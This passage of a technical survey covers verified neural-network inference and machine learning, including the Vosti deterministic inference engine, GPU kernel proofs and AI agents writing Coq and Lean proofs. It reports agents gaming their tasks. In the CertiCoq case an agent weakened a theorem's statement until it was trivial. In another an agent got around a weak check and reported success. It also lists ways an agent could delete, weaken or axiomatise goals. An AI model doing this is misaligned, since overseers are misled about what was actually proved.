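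The correct answers for most programs were known in advance, either by construction, by trying every 32-bit input, or from an input that violates the property. For some of the safe programs, the answers come from tools that assume real arithmetic, so they are less certain. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
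|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers were right 11% of the time and wrong 3% of the time. Most wrong answers were false alarms, but PeSCo reported ten faulty programs as safe. The average success rate fell quickly with size, from 42% on programs with a single small layer to less than 10% on each group of whole networks. The group most like an agent has 296 programs with small networks trained by reinforcement learning for tasks such as balancing a pole or docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other seven verifiers solved none.

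Part of the difficulty is that networks call functions such as exponentials, whose exact results depend on the C library. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one library, the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka almost disappeared, but some other verifiers did worse. Proved approximations of such functions exist, and *Dandelion*, which checks them with a CakeML binary, could supply one piece of a more reliable library.

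Later versions have not improved steadily. ESBMC's correct answers rose from 162 in the 2024 edition of the annual verification competition to 231 in 2025, when it also gave ten incorrect answers, and fell to 114 in 2026, when it gave no incorrect ones. Everyone who built the benchmark works on ESBMC, although they did not change the tool for this study. They report that a mistake in one of its algorithms produced hundreds of wrong "safe" verdicts in 2022 and 2023 and went unnoticed until an earlier version of the benchmark exposed it. A proof assistant's small checker is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but none of these verifiers has had its answers checked by one in the benchmark.

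### From small programs to deep networks

The difficulty in a hand-written proof for a network's inference code would instead be the size of the error bound. The code is mostly loops of multiplications and additions, and the Jacobi work already relies on a verified routine for them.

Suppose each layer of a network has 256 inputs, the absolute values of the weights leading to any one output add up to at most 10, and all values passed between layers lie between 0 and 1. In single precision, each layer's own rounding error is then at most about 0.00015, and the layer can also multiply the error it receives by up to 10. The worst-case bound is about 0.0017 after two layers, 1.7 after five and 170,000 after ten. After five layers the bound is larger than the whole range of the values, so `best` could pick any action without violating its specification.

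Actual errors would normally be far smaller, since rounding errors partly cancel and real inputs seldom trigger the worst case in every layer, but a proof of a worst-case bound can't rely on that. Tracking the range of each value separately would give a tighter bound than this crude calculation, though the error could still grow with every layer. The growth stops if no layer can enlarge a difference between its inputs, the property that ρ < 1 gives Jacobi iteration. Some networks have this property by design, including 18 small ones in NeuroCodeBench, but a developer has to choose it before training.

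A specification can also require the exact floating-point result of a reference program, with no mention of real numbers. This avoids the need for an error bound, but the code must perform its additions in a fixed order, which is hard to ensure on a graphics processor.

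## Vosti: a language-model inference engine with machine-checked proofs

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) describe Vosti, an inference engine from Duke University that runs language models on a graphics processor (GPU). An inference engine is the server program that runs a trained network for its users. Vosti must compute exactly the same bits for each request as it would if it were handling that request alone, whatever else the server is doing.

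### How serving a model changes the bits

A language model reads text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it computes a logit, a score for how well that token would continue the text. A sampler picks one token, the engine adds it to the text, and the model computes the next logits. A sampler that always picks the token with the highest logit applies `best` to a very long list of logits.

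To compute new logits, the model needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The engine stores these in a KV-cache to avoid recomputing them. Engines also use other optimizations that should not affect the answer. They process many users' requests in one batch, adding and removing requests as they arrive and finish. They split long prompts into chunks so that one user doesn't hold up the rest. They compute many positions of a prompt at once (prefill) but usually generate new text one token at a time (decoding). They can reuse cached results when two prompts begin alike, and when memory runs short, they delete some cached results and recompute them later.

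All of these choices change the shapes of the arrays sent to the GPU. GPU kernels (programs that run on the GPU, unrelated to operating-system kernels like seL4) often divide the work according to array shape, so a different shape can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. When two logits are nearly equal, a difference in rounding can make `best` select a different token, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

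This causes practical problems. An operator may be unable to reproduce a strange answer that depended on which other requests were in the batch. In reinforcement learning, the engine that generates text and the code that trains on it can assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

### Determinism as a specification

Qin and colleagues first fix a configuration W, which includes the weights, the number formats and everything about the platform that affects computed values. Each output of the engine is a record of the exact bits of the logits and the chosen token. For a run T and a request r, view(r, T) lists r's records in order, omitting other requests and steps in which r produced nothing.

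An engine is deterministic if, for any two finite runs T₁ and T₂ with the same W, and any two requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

view(r₁, T₁) ≤ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≤ view(r₁, T₁),

where ≤ means "is an initial part of". If one run has produced three tokens for its request and the other only two, the first two records must agree to the last bit. The initial sampler state includes any source of randomness, so the definition also covers engines that choose tokens at random.

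Like seL4's confidentiality theorem, this property compares two runs, but the proof reduces it to a statement about a single run. Let h be a request's history, meaning its prompt and the tokens produced so far, and let Forward(W, h) be the logits that the engine would compute for h alone, starting with an empty cache. The main theorem is that whenever the engine outputs logits for a request, they equal Forward(W, h). Determinism follows by induction. Two requests with the same history get the same logits, so the sampler picks the same token for both, and their histories still match at the next step.

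### The cache invariant

Vosti follows the design of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. Qin and colleagues wrote it in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool that checks annotated Rust programs using an SMT solver. The cache is the hardest part to get right, because a request may read values that the engine computed for another user's request.

Suppose each page of the cache holds results for two tokens. One user's text is "the light is red" and another's is "the light is green". The engine stores "the light" once, in page 7, and the two endings in pages 2 and 9. The invariant covers every text q with cached results and every position p in it:

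the cache entry for position p of q = f_KV(W, q, p),

where f_KV is the result that a fresh run, without a cache, would compute at that position. It depends only on the tokens up to p. The last entry of page 9 must therefore equal, to the last bit, the result for "green" after "the light is". This remains true after both users have gone.

Suppose memory runs short and the engine deletes page 2. The requirement on page 2 disappears with it, and nothing else changes. Then a third user sends "the light is red". The engine finds page 7, attaches it to the new request and recomputes the ending in a free page. By the invariant, page 7 holds what a fresh run would have computed, so the new entries satisfy the invariant too.

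A fourth user's text, "a light is green", ends with the same two tokens as page 9, but the results in page 9 depend on "the", so reusing them would be wrong. The engine uses hashes to find candidate pages, then compares the tokens themselves, the depth in the text and the parent page, which for page 9 is page 7. This check would wrongly accept page 9 if the engine could delete page 7 and store "a light" there while page 9 still listed page 7 as its parent. The engine therefore deletes only pages that have no children and that no request is using. It also looks up all reusable pages before it registers the ones that the current step will fill, so no request can rely on results that don't exist yet.

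### The function symbol between two proofs

The engine proof contains no floating-point arithmetic. It represents each GPU operation K, such as a matrix multiplication, by a function symbol f_K and assumes that the result for a request with input x is f_K(x). The proof uses nothing about f_K except that equal inputs give equal outputs. A separate verifier has to justify the assumption by showing that a kernel computes the same bits for a request in any batch as for that request alone.

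The kernels are in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programs. For matrix multiplication, the verifier compares a run L on a batch of M rows, one per token, with a run R on a single row. The contract is:

if row x of L's input equals row 0 of R's, and both runs use the same weights, then row x of L's output equals row 0 of R's.

Row x must get the same result in a batch of M rows as it does alone, for every M and every x below M. Suppose the kernel handles four rows at a time. Row 6, counting from 0, is the third row of the second group in the batch, but the same row alone is the first row of the first group. The verifier pairs these two groups and checks that both loops multiply the row by the same pieces of the weights, in the same order. An SMT solver handles the index arithmetic. The verifier needs no model of rounding, because both runs do the same operations on the same numbers.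 The group size may depend on the shape of the weights but never on M, because the loops might then not match.

Attention is harder because the loops can have different lengths. A token may use only the tokens before it, so the kernel masks later ones. If the batch contains later tokens, the loop goes through extra blocks of the cache that are entirely masked for the token's row. The verifier proves that these iterations leave the row's running totals unchanged, so it can skip them when it pairs the two loops.

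### The size of the proof

| Component | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 14,043 lines | 876 lines | 64,952 lines |
| GPU kernels | 3,028 lines | 500 lines | none needed |
| Kernel verifier | 17,182 lines | none | none |

Of the 876 lines in the engine's specification, 168 define determinism and the other 708 state what the proof assumes about operations outside Verus. The engine has 4.6 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 27 per verified line of C in seL4's first proof, but in Verus a solver fills in many steps that seL4's proof had to spell out. Verus checks the engine in 53 seconds on a machine with 64 processor cores. The kernels need no hand-written proof. Their verifier takes about 17 seconds per configuration, but it is larger than the engine and has not been proved correct.

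### Tests against vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and another popular engine, SGLang, have modes meant to make results independent of the batch. Qin and colleagues tested whether the full list of logits stayed identical when they changed the batch, the chunking, the use of prefill or decoding, or the reuse of the cache. For the prefill test, an engine wrote a reply of fixed length, and a second engine then received the prompt and parts of this reply as one prompt. The table gives the number of mismatches, with the number of comparisons in the column headings.

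| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, all tests (784) | Gemma 3 4B, batch (296) | Gemma 3 4B, chunking (90) | Gemma 3 4B, prefill or decoding (384) | Gemma 3 4B, cache reuse (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 502 | 226 | 90 | 379 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 0 | 103 | 90 | 379 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 0 | 54 | 90 | 192 | 1 |
| SGLang, default | 515 | 215 | 48 | 379 | 12 |
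| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 0 | 90 | 20 | 379 | 4 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 382 | 40 | 20 | 381 | 5 |
| Vosti | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FlashAttention 3 is a library of attention kernels, and "Triton" here means kernels written in the Triton language. Three of the four special modes matched everywhere on Llama, but all four failed in every category on Gemma. Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches. In vLLM's Triton kernel, a fully masked block could change a running maximum from minus infinity to zero, which altered later rounding. Vosti's kernel verifier examines exactly this kind of step. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decoding. Qin and colleagues don't call these differences bugs, since the modes may still serve their purpose, and the differences are failures only under the strict standard of identical bits.

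Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models with up to 31 billion weights. The theorem already implies this result, so the tests mainly check its assumptions, including those about the compiler and the GPU.

Vosti decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it processes prompts (prefill) more slowly than vLLM or SGLang. In a simulated workload of four long conversations, where decoding took over 90% of Vosti's time, it finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes were faster than Vosti. Vosti would compare less well on workloads that are mostly long prompts.

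An engine can produce repeatable output without a proof. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the engine decode at full speed, then replays the tokens in a fixed shape and rolls back when the results differ. The replay adds work at run time whenever a user requests repeatable output, whereas Vosti's proofs need checking only when its code changes.

### What Vosti's proofs take on trust

A fault in any of these parts could make two runs differ without invalidating a proof:

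- Verus with its solver, and the Rust compiler, which turns the proved source code into a program.
- The kernel verifier, including its translation of Triton code and its rules for when matching operations give equal bits.
- The translation of each kernel contract into the assumption about f_K that Verus uses. Verus doesn't check the kernel verifier's results again.
- The Triton compiler, the GPU, and the Nvidia software that the engine calls at run time.

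Vosti relies on the Triton compiler being correct, whereas seL4's binary check removes the need to trust GCC. If Triton compiled a verified loop into code that adds in a different order for large batches, neither proof would detect the change.

The attention proof also assumes that certain numbers are finite. A masked token gets the weight 0, but the kernel still multiplies this weight by the token's stored value. If that value is infinite, the result is NaN. The verified Jacobi solver tests for this problem on every round, but Vosti doesn't check for it at run time.

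### A wrong answer, reliably

Qin and colleagues state that determinism is not functional correctness. An engine would satisfy the definition if it always returned zeros as logits and token 0, or if it loaded the weights in the wrong order and wrote the same nonsense each time. The definition also doesn't require progress, so an engine may accept a request and never answer it, a failure that the verified cryptographic server's theorem rules out.

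The theorem also holds only for one GPU and a fixed configuration, so answers may differ after a change of compiler version, number format or hardware. It does not cover timing, which may let users who share a cache learn about each other's prompts.

Many ordinary mistakes in machine-learning code happen the same way on every run. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong attention masks, padding conventions and data layouts among the common ones. Determinism helps an engineer reproduce such a mistake but doesn't prevent it.

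Still, the engine proof supplies part of a correctness proof, because it shows that batching and caching never change the result of Forward, which is a composition of the functions f_K. A full proof must also show that each f_K is the right operation, such as attention, and that their composition is the intended model.

### Proofs that a GPU kernel computes the right formula

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) takes on the first of these tasks. PTX is the low-level language that most programs for Nvidia GPUs pass through. In the paper's model, a thread's loads can return any value, but a run counts only if these values agree with the rules for shared memory. For example, if thread 0 writes 1 to x, both threads wait at a barrier, and thread 1 then reads x, the rules allow it to read only 1. Where Nvidia's documentation is ambiguous, the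 model allows more behaviours, so a mistake there is more likely to block a proof than to make a false one succeed.

Koska and colleagues verified several kernels, including an attention kernel that computes the standard formula, softmax(αQKᵀ)V, and a sequence of three kernels that sends tokens to one of two sub-networks. The kernels total 454 instructions and took 34,034 lines of Lean to verify. Proof length depends heavily on the hardware features a kernel uses. A plain matrix multiplication has 42 instructions and 1,923 lines of proof, while one that uses a recent GPU's asynchronous copying and matrix units has 98 instructions and 16,973 lines. They also proved that every permitted launch has at least one complete run, which guards against the kind of error that once left CakeML's theorem applying to no machine.

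Koska and colleagues prove that their kernels compute the intended formula, but they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, and their kernels are hand-written and simpler than those in production. Their proofs complement Vosti's almost exactly, because Vosti's verifier checks that a kernel's output bits are reproducible and does not check the formula. Even a kernel with both proofs would have no proven bound on its rounding error.

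*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically compares production PTX kernels with reference implementations and looks for missing synchronisation. For example, a kernel may read a result before the GPU's matrix unit has finished writing it, and tests miss this fault whenever the unit finishes in time. Of 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, the tool verified 105 and flagged 64 for possible faults. Some of its findings led to repairs in vLLM and three other projects. The tool uses real rather than floating-point arithmetic and usually needs fixed array sizes, whereas Vosti's contracts cover every batch size. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier checker that can't handle kernels whose control flow depends on the data. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*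 (2026) verifies floating-point code that language models wrote, partly because generated kernels can pass a finite set of tests and still be wrong.

### Accelerators with their own instructions

Some chips can compute a whole network layer with a single command. Compiled code gives such a command by storing values at special addresses, as the light switch's processor does to control its relay, except that the last store starts a long computation. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a formal model of the chip, that the commands compute the same result as the code they replace.

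Their largest example is a linear layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix and adds a constant to each output. The source has five loops, while the chip, a speech-recognition accelerator, runs 28, nested up to seven deep, and spreads the data over many small memories. A person first rewrites the source in 29 small steps until its loops line up with the chip's, then states which element of each array corresponds to which memory cell, and an SMT solver checks the rest.

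They verified four of six mappings at the sizes of the real hardware. They could verify the linear layer only at reduced sizes. One version took about five hours, and the real size exceeded the six-hour limit. The method treats the chip's special number formats as function symbols, like Vosti's f_K, so it can't check whether the chip multiplies accurately. Its results also depend on the rewriting rules and the model of the chip being correct.

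### From an engine to the model it should run

No language-model inference engine appears to have been proved to match the mathematical definition of its model. George and colleagues provide the part of such a proof closest to that definition. In their system, TorchLean, a network is a function defined in Lean that can work on real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. They proved that the fast, block-by-block form of attention equals the textbook formula and, for supported networks, that the code for computing gradients, which training needs, computes the true derivative. When TorchLean runs a model on a GPU, however, it calls kernels labeled as unverified. Koska and colleagues' attention proof is also in Lean and ends at the same formula, so connecting it to TorchLean wouldn't require moving between proof assistants, as connecting seL4 to CompCert would.

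*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) takes a less demanding approach. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, is a stack of similar blocks. Andric's tool copies each block's weights into a simple, explicit format, runs the copy on a few prompts and records how far its outputs are from the original's. It also records hashes of the files, so anyone can repeat the measurement on the same files. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, Andric used four short prompts and ten harder ones, and the copy predicted text almost exactly as well as the original.

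Andric calls these records certificates, but they differ from the evidence that CompCert's checkers examine, because they cover only the prompts he tried. To say something about all inputs, he proved a theorem in Lean. Let εᵢ be the largest error that the copy of block i makes on any input, and Lᵢ the largest factor by which block i can enlarge a difference. Then the copy F̂ of the whole model F satisfies

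‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_last.

The measured errors can't stand in for εᵢ, which has to hold for every input. The factors Lᵢ are a greater obstacle, as they were for rounding errors in deep networks. For five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks, Andric's estimates of Lᵢ lie between about 160,000 and 600,000. If each of the 21 blocks after the first had the smallest of these factors, the formula would multiply the first block's error by more than 10¹⁰⁹, while the largest difference he observed inside the model was 2.13.

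## Proofs written by AI systems, and what they do to the cost

The person-year figures for CompCert, CakeML and seL4 are for proofs that people wrote by hand. In 2026, AI agents began to produce thousands of lines of proof in days. In these programs, a language model reads files, runs tools and reacts to the results until a task is finished. If agents can do the same for a new proof chain, the older figures will overestimate at least part of the work it requires.

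### Why nobody has to trust the proof writer

A proof assistant's small checker has to confirm every step, so it doesn't matter who wrote a proof or how. A wrong proof from an AI agent only wastes computing time. CompCert likewise checks its register allocator's output instead of trusting the allocator.

The checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement. It doesn't check whether the statement and the definitions in it match what people meant. Suppose someone asks an agent to write `best` and prove it correct, and the agent shortens the specification to 0 ≤ r < n. A function that always returns 0 meets that specification, and its proof is trivial. The agent could also add a precondition that no list satisfies, or declare the goal an axiom. A simple search of the file will find a new axiom, but someone has to compare the statement with what was intended to notice the other two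 changes.

Checking that formal statements match the intended theorems can become a larger job than writing the proofs. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a collection of economics and computation papers that AI agents translated into Lean. By July 2026 it had 986,391 lines covering 24 papers, and Lean had accepted all the proofs. Nobody had yet finished checking that the Lean statements match the theorems in the papers, a step the project calls the expensive human part.

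### A compiler pass in five days

CertiCoq is a partly verified compiler from Coq's own programming language to C and WebAssembly. One of its passes names every intermediate result, so that `f (g x)` becomes `let y = g x in let r = f y in r`. Human experts had spent several months proving a related pass correct. One of them had tried to prove this pass correct by hand but gave up because the proof was complicated and took too long.

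*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced the missing proof in February 2026. The agent first tried to finish the abandoned attempt, but it got stuck and repeated the same failures. It then started again with instructions to follow the finished proof of the related pass. The result has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the human proof. The work took about 96 hours over five days. The agent was active for about 63 of those hours and received 114 prompts. Many prompts only named the next task or told it to continue, but a few contained the idea for a hard case. Apart from two small repairs near the end of one file, no human wrote any proof code.

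At CompCert's early rate of about 14,000 lines per person-year, a proof of this length would take one person over six months. This comparison overstates the saving somewhat because the agent's proof is longer than one a person would write. Nobody recorded how many hours people spent supervising the agent, so the human labour still required is unknown.

The most serious fault was in the statement of a theorem the agent was trying to prove, that a program that never ends still never ends after compilation. As in CakeML's proofs, the statement relied on fuel. If the original program ran out with some amount, the compiled one had to run out with at least as much. But this pass can make programs take fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps before the pass and two after it. The agent deleted the "at least as much" condition and set the fuel to zero. Every program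 runs out of fuel if it starts with none, so the new statement was trivial, and Coq accepted it. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later theorem needed the original condition.

The published theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate. According to Paraskevopoulou's follow-up post, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), AI models later extended the proof to non-terminating programs and a richer source language, though with some frustration.

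### Lemmas that people had already proved

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) ran a larger test on Iris, a Coq library for proving programs correct when several threads share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules, kept the statements, and had an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 write new proofs. Their system, Aria, gives the agent one lemma at a time. If Coq rejects an attempt, Aria returns the failing line, the error message and the goal left to prove at that point, and the agent can try again up to 30 times.

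Aria also blocks placeholders, new axioms and new imports, and stops any proof step that runs longer than 300 seconds. After each attempt it checks that the lemma is still in the file and unchanged. Kan and colleagues consider this check essential, because an agent that can edit the file could otherwise pass Coq's checks by deleting or weakening the lemma.

The agent proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of Rust's standard libraries and all 318 in a library about regular languages. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the lemmas in the regular languages library.

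All these proofs were public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet and from the files' edit history. They also report that its proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma is trivial, but the model could still have remembered the main idea. For a stricter test, they chose 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, for which no Lean proofs existed. The agent proved all of them in under two hours. Coq proofs of the corresponding facts were public, so this is better evidence that the agent can work in an unfamiliar proof assistant than that it can find new arguments.

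Even without any memorisation, the test leaves out much of the work. Iris's developers had already chosen the definitions, split the theory into lemmas and put the lemmas in a workable order, and they knew that every statement was true. How the theory is split also makes a difference. The Lean version divides the material into 72 lemmas and the Coq version into 49, and the agent's first-attempt success rate was 90% in Lean and 76% in Coq.

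Results are weaker without this kind of preparation. In *ProofCoder*, Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 280 proof obligations that a verification tool had generated from C programs, 80 of them from Linux kernel code. Most had no known proof, and some may be false. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the agent proved 60% of the obligations, at an average of 8 cents per obligation for the general programs and 18 cents for the Linux code. An earlier agent with the same model proved 47%. Larger budgets brought little gain, so cost was hardly a constraint. An unproved obligation may be too hard for the agent, or it may come from a faulty program or a loop invariant that is too weak.

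### How much of seL4 can AI reprove?

Most tests on seL4 have used smaller models that researchers trained on part of its proofs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to suggest the next step of a proof. Isabelle runs the suggestions, and the system repairs some that fail, for example by replacing a nonexistent lemma name with a similar one that exists. It then discards any proof state for which it finds a counterexample and continues from the most promising of the rest. If the search fails, it passes the best remaining states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls automatic provers.

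The table shows the results on about 2,800 seL4 theorems that were not in the training data. Selene and FVEL are earlier systems in which a language model writes the whole proof at once.

| System | Theorems proved | Share of human proof lines these cover |
|---|---|---|
| Selene | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| FVEL | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% | 15.0% |
| He and colleagues | 77.6% | 36.2% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to effort. Most seL4 theorems have short proofs, and the system proved only about 20% of the 393 whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. If effort is proportional to proof length, as it was for seL4, the system could have saved about a third of the proof writing, even though it proved 77.6% of the theorems.

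He and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. The generated proofs share little text with the human ones, and the similarity falls as the proofs get longer. The system still proved 69.8% of theorems from parts of seL4 absent from the training data.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their model, AutoReal-Prover, proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from files that the seL4 developers designate as important. It also has 7 billion weights, but it writes each proof in one go, with the relevant definitions and lemmas in its prompt. The paper compares the 51.67% with Selene's 27.06%, which was measured on a different set of 340 theorems. Selene proved 5.6% of the theorems that He and colleagues used, so the choice of theorems can change a system's score by a factor of almost five. We therefore can't tell from the two 2026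 results which system is better.

Neither study tested a large agent like Aria's on the seL4 proofs. He et al. did give one seL4 theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and both failed, partly by citing lemmas that don't exist. But the models had only a few rounds of error messages to work with, while Aria's agent can read the whole project and retry 30 times.

### Whole systems verified by agents

Several projects from the second half of 2026 started without any existing proof to reconstruct, and in most of them the agents wrote the programs as well:

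- **A just-in-time compiler.** *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that generates machine code while a program runs, with proofs that reach down to that machine code. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine, the tests, the models in Lean and the proofs, under one researcher's guidance. The first version, for RISC-V processors, took about ten working days.
- **An operating-system kernel.** *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a verification of xv6, an existing small kernel for teaching. It took 102 days and less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the rent for several cloud computers.
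- **A stack from application to chip.** *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is one person's account of building a system in five weeks with consumer AI products, up to the point of sending the chip design for manufacture. The strength of the verification varies from layer to layer.
- **Security software.** *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes programs in SPARK, a version of the Ada language whose tools prove properties of code largely automatically. Its developers estimate that agents cut the cost of this level of assurance by a factor of 20 to 40.

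These are the developers' own accounts. The xv6 agents processed 174 billion input tokens, nearly all from a cache, and produced 235 million output tokens. A flat subscription price may be far below what it costs to provide that much computation. The project also needed a lot of direction, with 6,058 prompts in 102 days, or about 59 a day.

Cutting seL4's roughly 20 person-years by a factor of 20 to 40 would leave six months to a year of work for one person. There is no evidence yet that the same reduction would apply to seL4, because SPARK's solvers already do much of the work that seL4's developers did by hand.

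*The Prover Is the Judge* also reports faults that the proofs did not catch. One encoder for post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one of its parameter sets, and a transposed key derivation passed every proof obligation. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build entire verified projects in Lean, avoids part of this problem by giving credit for a project only if the agent proves every specification. Otherwise, an agent could get credit for the easy proofs while its code violated a specification it hadn't proved.

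### Two bugs outside the lean-zip proofs

lean-zip is an implementation of the zlib compression format that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

Taken alone, this theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.

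A blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing in the files would show the code was verified, and asked a Claude agent to look for faults. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of malformed inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105 million executions they found two bugs, but no memory error in lean-zip's own code.

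The first was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The computer does this sum in 64 bits, so it wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, which overwrites other memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if the size listed in it for its contents is that large. The error affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and the proofs couldn't reveal it because they assume that the runtime works.

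The second bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. The code read a size from a file's header and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The two bugs need different fixes. Someone could specify the archive reader and prove it correct in Lean with the same methods as the rest. The runtime needs either its own proof or a compiler like CakeML, whose theorem covers the runtime and garbage collector. In a follow-up post, Paraskevopoulou imagines AI-written programs whose users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. Users of lean-zip still have to trust more than that, as do users of any program whose proofs cover only the source code.

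### What still takes people's time

The link that Klein and colleagues found between person-weeks and lines of proof no longer holds when agents write the proofs. CertiCoq's new proof is 47% longer than the proof it was modeled on, but took days instead of months. Proof length may still predict computing time.

Klein and colleagues found that the size of the specification for each seL4 system call grows in proportion to the size of its C code. A standard measure of software size based on user requirements predicted code size poorly. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an agent-built system ten times the size of seL4 would need about ten times as much specification, and people would have to decide whether all of it is right. Klein and colleagues suggest proving short, general properties of a large specification, as they did with integrity and confidentiality, so that reviewers can concentrate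 on the short statements.

Finding invariants lies somewhere between specification and proof. The published figures for seL4, where invariants took over six person-years, don't separate the time spent discovering them from the time spent proving that the kernel preserves them. Aria and the seL4 provers automate only the proving, since they are given the statements. CertiCoq provides a small example of discovery. The agent's initial theorem covered a compiled expression but not the code that would run after it, so it was too weak for the induction. Paraskevopoulou pointed this out, and the agent corrected it. In the tests by Afonso and colleagues, the agent did worst on obligations about loop invariants, proving about half of those from the general programs.

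People also chose the architecture in the projects that describe how it was chosen. CertiCoq's agent stalled on an abandoned partial proof, and succeeded after Paraskevopoulou told it to start again and follow the structure of a finished one. When SafeJIT's agents moved the proofs to Intel-type processors, one agent first worked alone for a week. The researcher then suggested writing all the specifications first and proving the functions in parallel. The agent divided the functions among 22 others, with about six usually working at a time, and the main theorem was complete within three days.

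There is less evidence about maintenance. On seL4, even a small change could take a person-year if it broke assumptions that other proofs relied on. Agents can probably repair many broken proofs cheaply, but somebody has to decide what should replace a broken invariant. Agents' proofs can also be fragile. The first versions from Aria's agent often listed every case separately, so adding a case to a definition could break them. Kan and colleagues added a second agent that rewrites accepted proofs to depend less on the number, order and automatically generated names of the cases. This second agent stops after two rounds, even if some style faults remain.

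## How far a comparable chain could reach into a learning agent

AI agents have made proofs less work to write, but a proof still needs a statement worth proving and an exact definition of everything the statement mentions. The verified systems built so far had both, though they differ in what their theorems cover, what they assume without proof, and how much work they took.

| System | Top specification | Lowest layer the theorem reaches | Main assumptions | Lines of code and proof | Effort |
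|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Behaviour of the C program | Assembly code | Source has no undefined behaviour; assembler and linker are correct | About 5,900 of compiler, 32,000 of proof (2009) | 3 person-years by 2009, about 6 later |
| CakeML | Behaviour of the source program, or a function in HOL4 | Machine code; on Silver, a Verilog design | Start-up code and processor model are correct; the program may run out of memory | About 100,000 in all | No published total |
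| seL4 | Abstract specification, with integrity and confidentiality | Binary, on two processor families | Assembly, boot code and cache handling are correct; devices don't corrupt memory | 7,500 of verified C, 200,000 of proof at first | 11, 20 or 25 person-years, depending on what one counts |
| Light switch | Set of allowed traces | Processor design | The network card reports real commands; hardware tools are correct | About 3,000 for the RISC-V model alone | Several people over several years |
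| MDP solvers | Textbook value of a policy | Functions in Isabelle, exported to Standard ML | Code generator and ML compiler are correct; the MDP matches reality | About 13,000 in all | Not reported; about 1 person-year at CompCert's rate |
| Jacobi solver | Solution over the real numbers, within a tolerance | C code | The matrix meets the preconditions | About 60 of C, 16,000 of proof | Between 5 and 6 person-months |
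| Vosti | Same bits for the same request | Rust code and Triton kernels | Triton compiler, GPU and kernel verifier are correct | 17,071 of code, 64,952 of proof | Not reported |

### What the verified systems have in common

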